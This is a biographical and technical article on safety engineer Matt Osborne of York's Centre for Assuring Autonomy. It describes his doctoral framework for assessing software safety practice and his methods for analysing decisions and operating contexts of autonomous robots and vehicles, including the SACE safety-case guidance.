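# Matt Osborne: career and safety engineering work at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy

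## Career, role at York and present position

Matt Osborne (Matthew Steven Osborne) is a British safety engineer who works on systems that depend on software, especially autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control. He was a consultant to engineering organisations before moving into research at the University of York, where he worked with the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) and took a doctorate in computer science. By early 2026 he was an independent consultant and a Visiting Fellow at the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA). He is not the Oxford professor Maike Osborne, who in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) called with Fazl Barez for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

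### What a safety engineer has to show

Safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. A hospital that has run a delivery robot for a year without an accident may well feel confident in it, but that record does little to justify the confidence, because it is weak evidence about rare events and about how the robot will behave next year with new software. A safety engineer wants to know what could go wrong, what would stop it, and how anyone can tell.

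Safety engineers usually start with a hazard, a state of the system that could lead to harm. Suppose the hospital's robot carries linen along the corridors. One hazard is that the robot is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. If it travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes a fifth of a second to react and then slows by one metre a second every second, that distance is a little over 1.4 metres. The robot can enter this state without harming anyone, because people often step aside. The engineer does not want to rely on that, and so works back from the hazard to its causes: worn brakes, a wet floor, a dirty sensor, or software that mistakes a person in a wheelchair for furniture. The engineer then sets a requirement for each cause (for example, that the software must report any person within three metres in time for the brakes to act) and needs evidence that the robot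 meets each requirement.

Software does not injure anyone by itself, so Osborne (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, uses "software safety" to mean the contribution that software makes to safety within a larger system. "Software safety practice" is the set of activities that assure and demonstrate that this contribution is safe. Software safety engineers do most of it, but Osborne also counts hardware, reliability and requirements engineers, project managers, and people in commercial and legal work. Commercial and legal work matters because, for example, an engineer may never see the failure data for a robot's sensor if the contract does not oblige the supplier to hand them over.

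All this work goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim for the linen robot might be that it is acceptably safe in dry, lit corridors among patients, visitors and staff. That claim would rest on smaller ones, at least one for each hazard, and those would rest on the brake tests, the sensor trials and the analysis of failures. The argument would no longer hold if the same robot were sent across a wet car park, even with its code unchanged.

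According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965, and it later spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings, cars that use machine learning, and AI systems. The documents can be long because they may have to cover single components as well as the whole system.

Autonomy makes a safety case harder to argue. When a porter pushes a linen trolley, the safety case can rely on the porter's eyes and training to avoid a child about to run out of a side ward. If the trolley drives itself, the case has to cover the noticing and deciding too. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them with methods that address it. Osborne is one of the article's ten authors, all from York. If this is right, his own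 move from conventional software safety to autonomous systems was less of a change of subject than it might seem.

### From consultancy to a doctorate

Most of what is public about Osborne's consulting comes from his thesis, where he refers to his personal experience with "a plethora of design and development organizations". He recalls that organisations often told him, with varying degrees of confidence, where their software safety work was going wrong, but that they often pointed to a symptom rather than the underlying cause. He says this motivated his doctorate, which offers organisations a way to find those causes. Because this account is based on his own recollection, it cannot show how common the problem is. Published documents do not name his clients or his employers before York, or give the title and start date of his post with the AAIP.

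Osborne's work is much better documented from 2021. An early-2021 paper by Mark Nicholson, Osborne and Richard Hawkins sets out an "As Desired" model, which describes the practice that would give the best safety outcomes. It is listed in the publications index of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association for people who work in the field. The same three wrote a second paper that year on what stands in the way of such practice. Nicholson and Hawkins supervised Osborne's doctorate, and both papers are on the same subject as the doctorate.

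Osborne soon began working on autonomy as well. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid proposed a process for analysing the decisions an autonomous system makes. The AAIP funded the paper, which they presented at SAFECOMP, a long-running international conference on computer safety, reliability and security. In 2023 Osborne and Nicholson wrote a discussion paper on the skills people need to adopt new technology safely.

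Five of the seven items listed under Osborne's name in mid-December 2025 are dated 2024, according to White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Osborne, Matthew"* (2025), a listing from the repository that York shares with Leeds and Sheffield. One is a journal article in *Safety Science* that came out of his doctorate. The other four concern autonomy: the joint article with McDermid, a paper on defining the context in which an autonomous system can operate safely, a paper on robots in the nuclear industry, and a paper on drones that inspect mines. For the last two, he worked with larger groups on particular machines.

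The thesis is dated November 2024, and Osborne deposited the examined version on 31 March 2025. In it he sets out a framework and a process with which an organisation can assess its own software safety practice and find what prevents improvement. Most of this would apply to an aircraft or a medical device with no AI in it. He deliberately avoids theorising about whether practice is poor, and why. His York years therefore produced two bodies of work, one about how engineers do their jobs and the other about machines that make decisions. The repository listing had nothing later than 2024, apart from the thesis, which York keeps in a separate collection.

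### The programme and the centre

The AAIP began in 2018 with money from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds research and education in engineering safety. Ibrahim Habli, one of the AAIP's academic leads, says in the foundation's profile of him, *Dr Ibrahim Habli*, that the programme was needed because AI and autonomy were already changing how people live and work, and there was no framework for managing the risks.

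Much of the programme's effort went into demonstrator projects, in which York and outside partners worked on safety assurance for a particular application. Lloyd's Register Foundation later counted 26 of them, in fields including shipping, space and healthcare. University of York's *Programme Fellows* lists visitors to the programme, including an engineer from BMW, scientists from the British defence laboratory Dstl and a consultant anaesthetist from Bradford. Osborne is not on the list. He seems to have worked within the programme, since in his thesis he thanks "friends and colleagues" in both the programme and the centre that followed it.

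The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) opened in spring 2024 as a partnership between the Foundation and the university. At the launch, the centre said its purpose was to deal with the safety problems that keep society from the full benefits of AI and autonomy. It works in fields including shipping, transport, and health and social care, and publishes its guidance for free. That guidance includes SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which explains how to build a safety case for an autonomous system. In March 2025, to widen the safety case, the centre published the BIG ("Balanced, Integrated and Grounded") argument, which combines technical claims about an AI system with claims about the people and institutions around it (Centre for Assuring Autonomy, 2025).

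Published figures for the funding of the AAIP and the centre are hard to reconcile. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* values the grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but also describes the centre as a £10 million partnership. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Radu Calinescu*, a profile of the York computer scientist who led the AAIP's work on the safety of AI, describes the AAIP alone as a £12 million programme. Together, the programme and the centre would come to £22 million, well above the grant. Presumably some of the larger figures include money from other sources or count the same money twice. The grant is the safest figure for the Foundation's own contribution.

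### The people he worked with

Richard Hawkins is Osborne's most frequent collaborator. Besides supervising Osborne's doctorate, he co-wrote at least five of the seven items in the repository listing, on both sides of Osborne's work. Like Osborne, he came to research from industry. According to a University of York profile from his time as a Senior Research Fellow in the AAIP, he had worked as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems, the defence company, and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. By October 2023 he was a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science. By his own account, which is close to Osborne's, he had long been interested in systems that use software for control, and as they became more autonomous he began to ask what engineers would have to do differently to demonstrate that the systems were safe.

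Mark Nicholson, the other supervisor, co-wrote with Osborne the two papers of 2021, the discussion paper on skills and the *Safety Science* article. Their joint publications are mainly about engineers and organisations, and much less about robots.

John McDermid is the centre's Director and the group's most public figure. He reviewed the British government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) and gave evidence on the subject to a House of Lords committee. He, Osborne and Hawkins wrote the 2022 paper on decision-making, and he is the first author of the joint article on the safety of autonomy.

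Habli also co-authored that article. He led part of the AAIP before moving to the CfAA, and *On the Meaning of AI Safety* also lists him as affiliated with SAINTS, a publicly funded centre at York that trains doctoral students in safe AI. His link with Osborne is looser than the others' and comes mainly through the programme.

Rob Alexander, a Senior Lecturer, co-wrote the *Safety Science* article, and Osborne credits him in the thesis as his mentor on academic writing. In early 2021 Alexander, Habli and Hawkins published a paper titled *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, so the group in which Osborne trained was quite ready to doubt safety cases, its main tool. In May 2026 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Blog* published Alexander's views on the risks of generative AI in safety-critical work.

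### Position in 2026

In early 2026, Osborne was a Visiting Fellow at the CfAA, working on how to assure the safety of software in AI and how to judge the safety of decisions made by autonomous systems. He was also self-employed, again as a consultant, advising on the safety of complex systems in which people and technology depend on each other.

The fellowship probably leaves him outside the university's regular staff. A scheme at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy awards four fellowships a year to people with non-academic employers who work on autonomous systems or AI in safety-critical fields. Fellows spend time with the York researchers and contribute in return, for example by reviewing regulations and standards, drafting guidance, or helping manufacturers meet their legal requirements. The centre says it needs such people to check that its guidance is fit for purpose and reaches those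 who should use it. An independent consultant with a York doctorate would suit that aim well, but it is not certain that Osborne's title comes from this scheme, which does not use the word "visiting".

Osborne's audience had also widened to include people who do not normally write safety cases. On 3 March 2026 he was due to speak in London at *Decisions by Design*, a one-day conference of BCS, the British professional body for computing. The organisers were a group for people who manage IT services and IT assets, and the programme covered software audits, cloud costs and the arrival of AI agents in company systems. Osborne's talk was about which features of human decision-making we can reasonably expect of a machine and which we should not.

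## A study of why software safety practice falls short

### Symptoms and causes

As a consultant, Osborne found that an organisation can easily mistake a symptom for a cause. For example, if a team's safety requirements are always late, managers might hire another engineer to write them. The requirements will still be late if the contract lets a supplier hold back the design data until the last month. In his thesis, Osborne wants organisations to look for "appropriately-distal" causes, which lie further back than the immediate trigger.

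He thinks the whole field has a similar problem. Over several decades, companies, researchers and standards committees have proposed new development lifecycles, new ways of writing requirements and new uses for fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes), but the complaints persist. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2024) gives the checklist as an example. A checklist is a good remedy if engineers are skipping steps in a sound procedure, but if the procedure itself is wrong, the checklist only gets them to follow it more faithfully.

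The evidence that past fixes failed is weak. Osborne says only that they "seem to have been largely ineffective", and some of his support is anecdotal. His literature review found no empirical study of how effective software safety practice is, which makes it hard to show that the fixes did not work. In the article, he and his co-authors argue that many changes were ineffective because the people who proposed them had analysed only part of practice, but in his thesis, ten months later, he weakens this to "perhaps because". The weaker claim is enough for his purpose, since an organisation that has examined only part of its practice cannot know whether the fault lies in the rest.

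### Three views of practice

Osborne divides practice into three views. Practice As Desired is the ideal, which may be unwritten. It reflects the aims of the people responsible for safety and how much risk they will accept. Practice As Required is the practice set out in defined processes, including open standards, which anyone can buy, and an organisation's in-house procedures, which are usually private. Practice As Observed is what engineers actually do.

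Earlier researchers mostly compared two views. The safety scientist Erik Hollnagel, for example, contrasted "work as imagined" with "work as done". Osborne and colleagues object that anyone who compares only two views has already assumed that the problem is in one of them.

They give the example of engineers who start on the software safety requirements before the component requirements are settled, although the official lifecycle puts these tasks in sequence. An auditor who checks the work against the procedure will record a failure. But if the early start keeps the project on schedule with no loss of safety, the organisation should change the procedure. If the engineers misread an ambiguous instruction, someone should rewrite it. If they follow the procedure and the result still falls short of practice As Desired, the procedure probably lacks an activity. Engineers may also do something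 useful that no procedure demands. The organisation then has to find out whether a required activity already does the same job and, if so, decide which to keep.

### From the 2021 papers to the thesis

The researchers had a more definite idea of the problem when the project began. In *An "As Desired" Model of the Software Safety Assurance Lifecycle*, Nicholson, Osborne and Hawkins (2021) wrote that good practice existed in standards and guidance but, anecdotally, was not reaching working engineers. They expected social and organisational obstacles to explain much of this, and planned to recommend ways round them. They based their "As Desired" model of practice on selected open standards.

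By 2024 Osborne no longer thought open standards could play this part. A committee cannot know how much risk a particular company will accept, and an auditor can check that a design meets a standard's clauses but not that it meets their intent. He points out that the requirements of BS EN 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, come from the committee members' expert judgement rather than an evaluation of data. He therefore moved open standards into practice As Required, where an organisation can assess them along with its own procedures. He also stopped predicting what the obstacles would be.

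The *Safety Science* article covers safety engineering in general and leaves each project to define its own practice As Desired. The thesis covers only software and offers a definition that organisations can adapt. The definition is based on five principles from Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, who call them "the immutable core of any software safety justification". Engineers must define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down, and satisfy them. They must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour in the software itself, and their confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk. Osborne turned these principles into 31 criteria that an analyst can check.

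### The process, step by step

Practice As Required consists of the open standard and the in-house procedures. In Osborne's process, an analyst models each of these, along with practice As Desired and practice As Observed, and then compares every pair of models. This takes ten steps, four for modelling and six for comparison.

In steps one to four, the analyst builds the models. The models of required or observed practice show the activities, their inputs and outputs, such as documents, and their order. In steps five and six, the analyst checks the in-house procedures and the open standard against practice As Desired. Step seven compares engineers' actual practice with the in-house procedures, and step eight compares those procedures with the open standard. Osborne insists that neither comparison is a compliance check, because he does not assume that the procedures or the standard are right.

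In steps nine and ten, the analyst looks for reasons behind any differences. Step nine is to ask whether engineers have departed from their procedures to get closer to practice As Desired. Step ten is to ask whether they have fallen back on an open standard they know from elsewhere.

A gap in one model does not by itself count as an impediment, because a standard may reasonably leave a detail to each company, and a company may leave it to its engineers. The analyst therefore looks for the missing detail in the other models and marks the gap for investigation if it is not there.

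The analyst goes back to the people concerned and asks why the difference exists. The organisation then lists possible mitigations and checks whether each would bring practice closer to As Desired and whether it could cause new problems elsewhere. It chooses one and repeats the relevant steps to see if it worked.

Osborne gives instructions for all of this, but he collected data only on the modelling and the comparisons. He explains that a single doctorate could not cover the rest, and that causes and remedies depend on the sector, the technology and the organisation. Those reasons are fair, but the gap is large, because he set out to help organisations tell causes from symptoms, and they do that during the investigation, which he did not test.

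He also limited the thesis to design and development, up to when a system enters service, so it does not cover how engineers deal with faults that appear in use. This limits the research more than the method, since the article describes the same process as suitable for any phase of a project.

### Why he adapted FRAM

Most safety procedures are long texts. BS EN 61508 alone has seven volumes, and readers have to follow cross-references to work out which activities depend on which. Osborne wanted a diagram that would show these dependencies and let an analyst compare two models at a glance.

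He considered about twenty notations and discarded those that could not show activities, their inputs and outputs, or the links between them. That left UML, a common language for software design; SPEM, which describes engineering processes; and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps activities and what each depends on. He then scored these on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether people could read the diagrams without training and draw them without special software. FRAM met all six, while UML and SPEM met two each.

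The comparison of notations was not very rigorous, because Osborne chose the criteria and did the scoring himself, and most of the criteria favour a simple notation. But not much depends on the result, because he accepts that a better notation may exist, and he and his colleagues say that any notation will do if it can show the necessary details.

In FRAM, a hexagon stands for an activity, and its six corners stand for input, output, precondition, resource, time and control. A precondition is the state a system must be in before something can happen. Osborne was modelling people's work, so he replaced it with the method they use. For the analysis of an aircraft component, the diagram might show a safety engineer as the resource, a fault tree as the method, a guidance document as the control and a project phase as the deadline.

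He also added triangles for documents and other items, each marked to show when it is needed, what quality it must have and whether it exists yet. The analyst colours each detail green for full agreement with the other model, amber for partial agreement and red for none. Red also marks an item that a standard implies but that no activity produces. For instance, a standard may require engineers to check their assumptions but not require anyone to write them down.

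### A military avionics programme

Osborne's main case is JB61834, his code name for a global company that makes electronics for military aircraft. The company gave him eight documents from one aircraft programme, and the programme's procedures had built up over more than twenty years. He found that the documents referred to another 103 that might be relevant to safety. The company took the five principles as its practice As Desired. Its open standard was ARP 4754A, a guide to developing civil aircraft and their systems, which aviation regulators accept as a means of compliance.

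To study practice As Observed, he interviewed a product safety engineer who had become the programme's internal safety assessor, and the software team lead, who had more than thirty years' experience. He asked each to describe the safety activities they carried out, then asked whether those activities were defined and whether they could follow them exactly. He did not show them his models, in case this influenced their answers.

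One of Osborne's criteria for practice As Desired is that every software safety requirement should cover a single point, unambiguously and in enough detail to be verified. He found no robust process in ARP 4754A for producing such requirements, so it did not meet the criterion. The company did not fill this gap. It kept a hazard log, a central record of hazards and their causes, but its documents did not show how information from the log reached the engineers who needed it, or consider whether the requirements were clear or verifiable.

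The software team lead's account partly explains this. The programme's early safety requirements had only restated what the software already had to do, and engineers thought them a waste of time. When the company upgraded the equipment mid-life, a review found that the safety requirements were not fit for purpose. They described what the software should do but not what it must not do. The software design authority was content to delete them, but a customer's team refused, so the engineers reworked them. The engineers also changed how they produced safety requirements, but nobody updated the official procedure.

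The engineers departed from the procedure in an attempt to improve on it, because it was weak. A manager who compared their work only with the procedure might respond with a checklist, which would undo their changes. Osborne is more cautious, and records a possible case of engineers "recovering a deficiency" as they worked, which the company should investigate. According to the team lead, even the new analyses missed some of the ways software could contribute to a hazard.

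Another weakness, according to the safety engineer, was that the programme divided its safety targets equally among ten systems, regardless of how much each contributed to a hazard. If the overall target were one dangerous failure in a million flying hours, each system would have to achieve one in ten million. The official plan assumed that every system would meet its target. When one did not, the engineers used an informal approach, developed over the years with different customers, to argue that other measures would prevent an accident.

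Some of the differences may be harmless, or even improvements. According to the documents, the project safety engineer was responsible for the software safety cases, but interviewees said the person who owned the hazard was responsible. Osborne thinks the second arrangement is probably more prudent and that the documents may be out of date.

The comparison with ARP 4754A was less straightforward because a "system" is a level of design in the standard but a product at JB61834. Osborne could not compare the two models directly and had to build extra ones. He found that neither the standard nor the company's procedures specified who should carry out the system safety analyses or when they should finish. He thinks this is too important to leave to individual engineers. He checked the company's practice against only the first of the five principles, so the case provides little evidence about whether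 its engineers satisfied the requirements they wrote.

The interviews are a bigger limitation. Osborne accepts that they show practice "as disclosed", which may differ from practice as observed. He would have preferred to watch engineers at work, but that would have needed independent observers and more time than a doctorate allows. The automatic transcription of the safety engineer's interview also failed, so he could only summarise it. The two interviewees' accounts do not fully match. The safety engineer said that a software hazard analysis named in the documents had been a more general study that ignored software failures. The team lead said that a software hazard analysis had been done, but at the wrong level of detail. They may have been talking about different analyses, but with only two interviews it is hard to tell.

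Osborne concedes that any diagram of work is itself a version of "work as imagined", but argues that nobody can compare the views of practice without first putting them into a common form. The company's representatives confirmed that the model of its procedures was accurate, and the company began using it to work out what training its staff needed.

### How he evaluated the process

Osborne judged his process against five goals. It should be complete and easy to use, represent every element of practice consistently, help an organisation find impediments to best practice, and work in any industry. He held two evaluation sessions, each with a questionnaire. The first also included a practical exercise, and he compared the resulting models with one another.

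He also modelled a draft international standard for health software to show that the process could be used outside avionics. This is good evidence that his notation can represent another industry's documents, but weaker evidence that the whole process would work there, because modelling a standard is only one of the ten steps.

The JB61834 case gave the company a specific list of possible impediments to investigate, several of which an ordinary audit could easily have missed. But Osborne had not confirmed that any of them caused poor practice. In his abstract he calls the process "an effective means" of identifying impediments. Elsewhere he writes that the example demonstrates the process's "potential efficacy", which is a better description of the case. He also proposes future work to gather more evidence for the claims in his evaluation.

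### Skills for emerging technology

The team lead at JB61834 credited the programme's successes to its people, not its processes. Osborne's process also depends on people, since every step needs someone with suitable qualifications and experience, and he leaves others to decide what counts as suitable.

In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, Osborne and Nicholson argue that existing safety standards are no longer relevant to robots, autonomous systems and machine learning. Engineers used to showing that they comply with a standard will have to decide for themselves what good practice is, and justify it. That takes critical thinking and the ability to devise and compare alternatives, skills that Osborne and Nicholson say existing frameworks for judging engineers' competence do not cover. Osborne's later article with McDermid takes a less drastic view of standards,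 calling only for additions to existing processes.

Osborne and Nicholson searched university prospectuses in Britain, Europe and North America for courses that taught the safety of such technology beyond an introductory level. They found them at only two universities, Hertfordshire and York, and York's course had twenty places a year. Osborne and Nicholson taught at or worked for York and urge funders to pay for more training, so they had an interest in finding a shortage. A shortage still seems likely, because the subject was so new.

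Employers were not much clearer about what they needed. Every quarter, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme asked the teams on its demonstrator projects which knowledge, skills and behaviours their work called for, and most could not say, even with help. Regulators have trouble finding expertise too. The paper cites a 2010 study by the sociologist John Downer, who found that the American aviation regulator could not hire and keep enough experts in complex technology and had quietly begun assessing the people who built aircraft instead of the aircraft.

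The authors also cite research that puts the "half life" of skills at about five years, and of technical skills at only two and a half. They suggest that professional bodies could review titles such as Chartered Engineer every five years, with criteria that make the review more than a formality. They sketch a framework for linking an organisation's tasks to the competence each requires, but say much more research is needed before anyone can confidently recommend what that competence should be.

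Nicholson and Osborne also contributed an audit of engineering safety skills to *Skills needed for the safe adoption of emerging technologies in engineering* (2023), a report by the RSA, a British charity that works on social policy. The report includes the full audit as an appendix.

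## Methods for analysing what autonomous systems decide and where they operate

### What changes when the machine decides

Osborne and Nicholson argued that engineers working on autonomous systems would have to decide for themselves what good practice is. Osborne's papers on autonomy suggest some good practices, starting from the premise that a machine that takes over a person's decisions can create new hazards or new causes of hazards.

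*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a robot in an office. A person carrying a parcel knows to take care at a blind corner or on a wet floor, but the robot may have no information that either is dangerous. Autonomy can also add a new cause to an old hazard, such as the robot's sensors failing to detect a glass door.

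The paper divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a conventional system, a person does the understanding and deciding, or the software follows rules that a person fixed in advance. Engineers can therefore deal with bad decisions mainly through training, procedures and supervision. If nobody supervises the machine, engineers have to analyse the safety of its decisions technically, as they would its brakes.

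People are also good at coping with situations nobody planned for. In 2022 the authors thought machine intelligence too narrow to be relied on for this. AI systems have since become much more general, but engineers still need evidence that a particular robot will respond safely to such situations.

Some autonomous systems need no new methods. McDermid and colleagues mention London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers limit access to the tracks and signals control the trains. Analysis is harder when a machine shares a road, hospital ward or office corridor with people who may behave unpredictably.

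### Analysing a decision, step by step

Osborne and colleagues found that earlier research on machine decisions usually assumed that designers already knew which behaviour was safe. Their five-step process, Decision Safety Analysis, is meant to help designers work that out.

First, the analyst identifies the features of the environment that matter to the task. For a driverless shuttle approaching a British roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right matters, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind does not.

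The second step is to find each point where the machine has to choose, and list its options. The list is usually short because the machine controls only its own speed and direction. For example, the shuttle can enter the roundabout or stop and wait. The analyst separates understanding whether a cyclist is there from deciding what to do about the cyclist, and marks both on an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart.

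In the third step, the analyst combines each option with the real state of the world and the machine's "belief state", its own record of the world. A cyclist may be present or absent, and the shuttle may or may not have registered one, which gives four combinations. With two options, there are eight cases to consider.

The fourth step is to work out what would happen in each case. The analyst records every dangerous case in a standard form that gives the task, the relevant surroundings and the decision. For example, the shuttle is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on its right, and the shuttle enters. Stopping can also be dangerous, because the vehicle behind may hit the shuttle if it brakes suddenly for a cyclist who is not there.

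In the last step, the analyst looks for ways to prevent the dangerous cases or limit the harm. This involves a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established technique in which analysts use guide words such as "more" or "less" to identify ways a design could depart from its intended behaviour. Osborne and colleagues apply it only to points in the diagram that could contribute to a dangerous case, whereas a full HAZOP would cover every point.

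Recording the machine's belief helps engineers see what to fix. If the shuttle registers the cyclist and enters anyway, they need to change how it decides, but a better decision rule will not help if the shuttle never registers the cyclist.

### From a blind corner to a safety requirement

The authors tried the process on small robots they were developing to deliver packages in a three-storey university building. The robots could open doors and use the lift through the building management system, which also controlled the lights and heating.

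In the published example, a robot travelling to its destination approaches a blind corner with a stationary object in its path. It can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. These four options and four combinations of fact and belief make 16 cases, of which the paper lists 14.

In the first case, the robot registers the corner but continues at the same speed, causing a collision. To prevent this, the authors require the robot to take blind corners into account when planning its route, slow to 0.25 metres a second as it approaches one, and give audible and visible warnings. At that speed, it would stop in about eight centimetres, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the hospital's linen robot.

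If the robot has not registered the corner, it will not slow down for it. The authors therefore also require the building management system to enforce lower speeds at blind corners. This works for corners formed by walls, but not when a bag left against a desk blocks the robot's view. In that case, the robot has to detect that it cannot see as far as usual, perhaps with a depth camera.

The robot might do the right thing by luck, such as taking another route without having registered the corner. The paper classes this as safe but based on "erroneous understanding". The robot might also register a corner that does not exist and stop abruptly, which could be unsafe.

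To deal with such false alarms, the authors require that the robot "shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners". No finite set of tests could show that a sensor never makes this mistake, so engineers would have to make the requirement measurable, for example by setting a maximum error rate. The authors accept that their requirements need more detail and that some limits can be hard to set, such as the distance at which a robot must detect an object.

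### How well the process worked

The process produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. A full HAZOP of the robots' tasks, done as a check, ran to 834 lines and took a great deal of time, but led to no further requirements for the robots.

This suggests that the shorter process had not left out anything important. It is weaker evidence about the effort saved, because the paper does not report how many hours either analysis took. Both analyses also relied on the same diagrams, so a hazard missing from the diagrams could escape both. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, stating that an incomplete description of the environment could lead an analyst to miss critical interactions.

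They had tested the process on only one robot system, in a building they could largely control, and did not claim that it would work elsewhere. They planned to try it outdoors, with several robots at once, and with robots that work with people on a shared task.

### SACE and the safety case

A list of dangerous decisions is only part of a safety case. In July 2022 the York group published *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), which sets out a process for building the rest. Osborne is the second of its six authors. SACE adds what autonomy requires to an organisation's existing conventional safety process. Each of its eight stages ends with a template for part of the safety argument, which engineers fill in with their own evidence.

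Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published a revised edition under the same title in July 2026. It keeps the eight stages and mainly changes the last one.

Stage 1 defines the operating context, meaning what the machine will do by itself and in what surroundings and situations. It gives the safety case an argument that this description is complete and correct. Stage 2 identifies the hazardous scenarios and supports the claim that none is missing.

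Decision analysis is the sixth of SACE's 31 activities and is part of Stage 2. In one of the guidance's examples, an insulin pump registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar but keeps the infusion rate the same. An analyst who looked only for faulty actions might overlook this, because the pump has not changed what it is doing.

In the 2022 paper, a robot that registers an obstacle and waits is "safe but inefficient", and the analyst can drop the case. But a similar table in the 2026 edition of the guidance lists waiting as a possible "obstruction hazard". For example, a robot waiting in a corridor could block people trying to leave during a fire. The shorter analysis saves time by dropping safe cases, so it depends on the analyst correctly judging which cases are safe.

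Stage 3 sets out how the whole system must behave to control the hazardous scenarios. These rules can include restrictions for when something goes wrong. For example, if a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, it might drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. Stage 4 turns the rules into requirements for smaller parts of the system and includes an argument that these requirements preserve the rules' intent.

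In Stage 5, engineers argue that the design can meet the requirements. A backup sensor adds little to this argument if it is identical to the first, because both will fail in the same conditions. In Stage 6, engineers look for dangerous failures that the design itself may introduce. For example, if the chosen cameras work badly in low, bright sunlight, a shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. The safety case has to cover such failures because a system can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that they don't rule out.

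Stage 7 covers what happens when the machine leaves its operating context. A farm robot may be safe in rain but not in snow, and the rain may turn to sleet while the robot is working. The safety case must show that the machine can recognise the change and keep the risk low. Handing control to a person may not be enough because, according to the guidance, a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. Stage 8 uses tests, simulations or mathematical proofs as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements.

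SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but leaves it to others to provide one. The guidance describes a British consultation that asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority.

The guidance also covers only work done before a system enters service, although the main claim in its template is that the system is safe throughout its operational life. An organisation would need other evidence to support that claim, such as plans for maintaining the system and monitoring it in use.

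Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* calls SACE the first method to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems. The foundation funded the work, and a standard for evaluating autonomous products already existed. But McDermid and colleagues say such standards mostly set goals and describe methods only in broad terms, so the claim may be fair if the emphasis is on "detailed".

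*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents SACRED, a method for railway systems still at the concept stage, and describes it as "highly influenced" by SACE. A group working on nuclear robots also reviewed its experience of applying SACE.

### How much of the world to describe

The later stages of SACE depend on the operating context that engineers define in Stage 1. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins, 2024) considers how detailed this definition should be. They divide it into a model of the surroundings, a description of what the machine can do by itself, and a set of operating scenarios, all of which an analyst needs. For example, an analyst cannot judge how serious a sensor failure on an airport shuttle would be without knowing whether the shuttle must cross junctions or pass pedestrians, and in what weather.

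If the definition of the operating environment is too sparse, the analyst will miss hazards. The SACE guidance describes an office model that lists "walls" and "doors" but not what they are made of. Some sensors, including lidar (which measures distance with laser light), may fail to detect translucent material, and an analyst using that model could easily overlook the danger. In a shuttle bus model, the word "people" may not distinguish adults from children.

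Too much detail also causes problems. An analyst could classify everyone in the building by height, age, clothing and headgear, and every piece of furniture by size, colour and texture, but the important features would then be hard to pick out. Osborne and Hawkins add that designers might assume the robot must recognise every entry, and so over-engineer it or produce recognition software that fits its training examples too closely.

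They propose starting with a rough description of the context and adding detail only when there is a reason to. The engineers make some design choices, update the context, analyse safety and revise the requirements, then repeat the cycle. The first description might mention only "moisture". The engineers' choice of camera and tyres then determines whether they should worry about rain on a lens or water on the floor.

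Osborne and Hawkins illustrate this with office delivery robots. Their first model divided the building into rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, and barred the robots from the stairs and toilets. They then used the 2022 decision analysis and a targeted HAZOP, which showed that some stationary objects might be hard to detect. They added three such objects to the model: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container.

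They tested the robots' sensors on these objects in a laboratory, varying the brightness, colour temperature and angle of the light. No single sensor could detect all three objects in all conditions. In darkness, the robot needed at least lidar and a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map of measured points. The results gave the engineers a minimum equipment requirement and a list of conditions in which the robot should restrict its operation or stop.

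In another of the paper's examples, the light falls to 11 lux or below, the artificial lighting fails and the robot's infrared camera stops working. Each might be manageable alone, but together they leave the robot effectively blind. The engineers therefore need to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera, and check that the robot slows down when it should. Passing clouds could move the light level back and forth across 11 lux, so the robot needs a margin to avoid repeatedly changing speed.

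Starting with a rough description is risky because the analyst has to notice what is missing, and a safety analysis may not reveal a feature that nobody has put into the model. The office example worked because someone knew, or found out, that sensors have trouble detecting certain objects. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach on only one application, built the models by hand and had not yet integrated the process with ordinary safety engineering. They presented it as a potential solution that needed further testing.

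### Adding to established safety work

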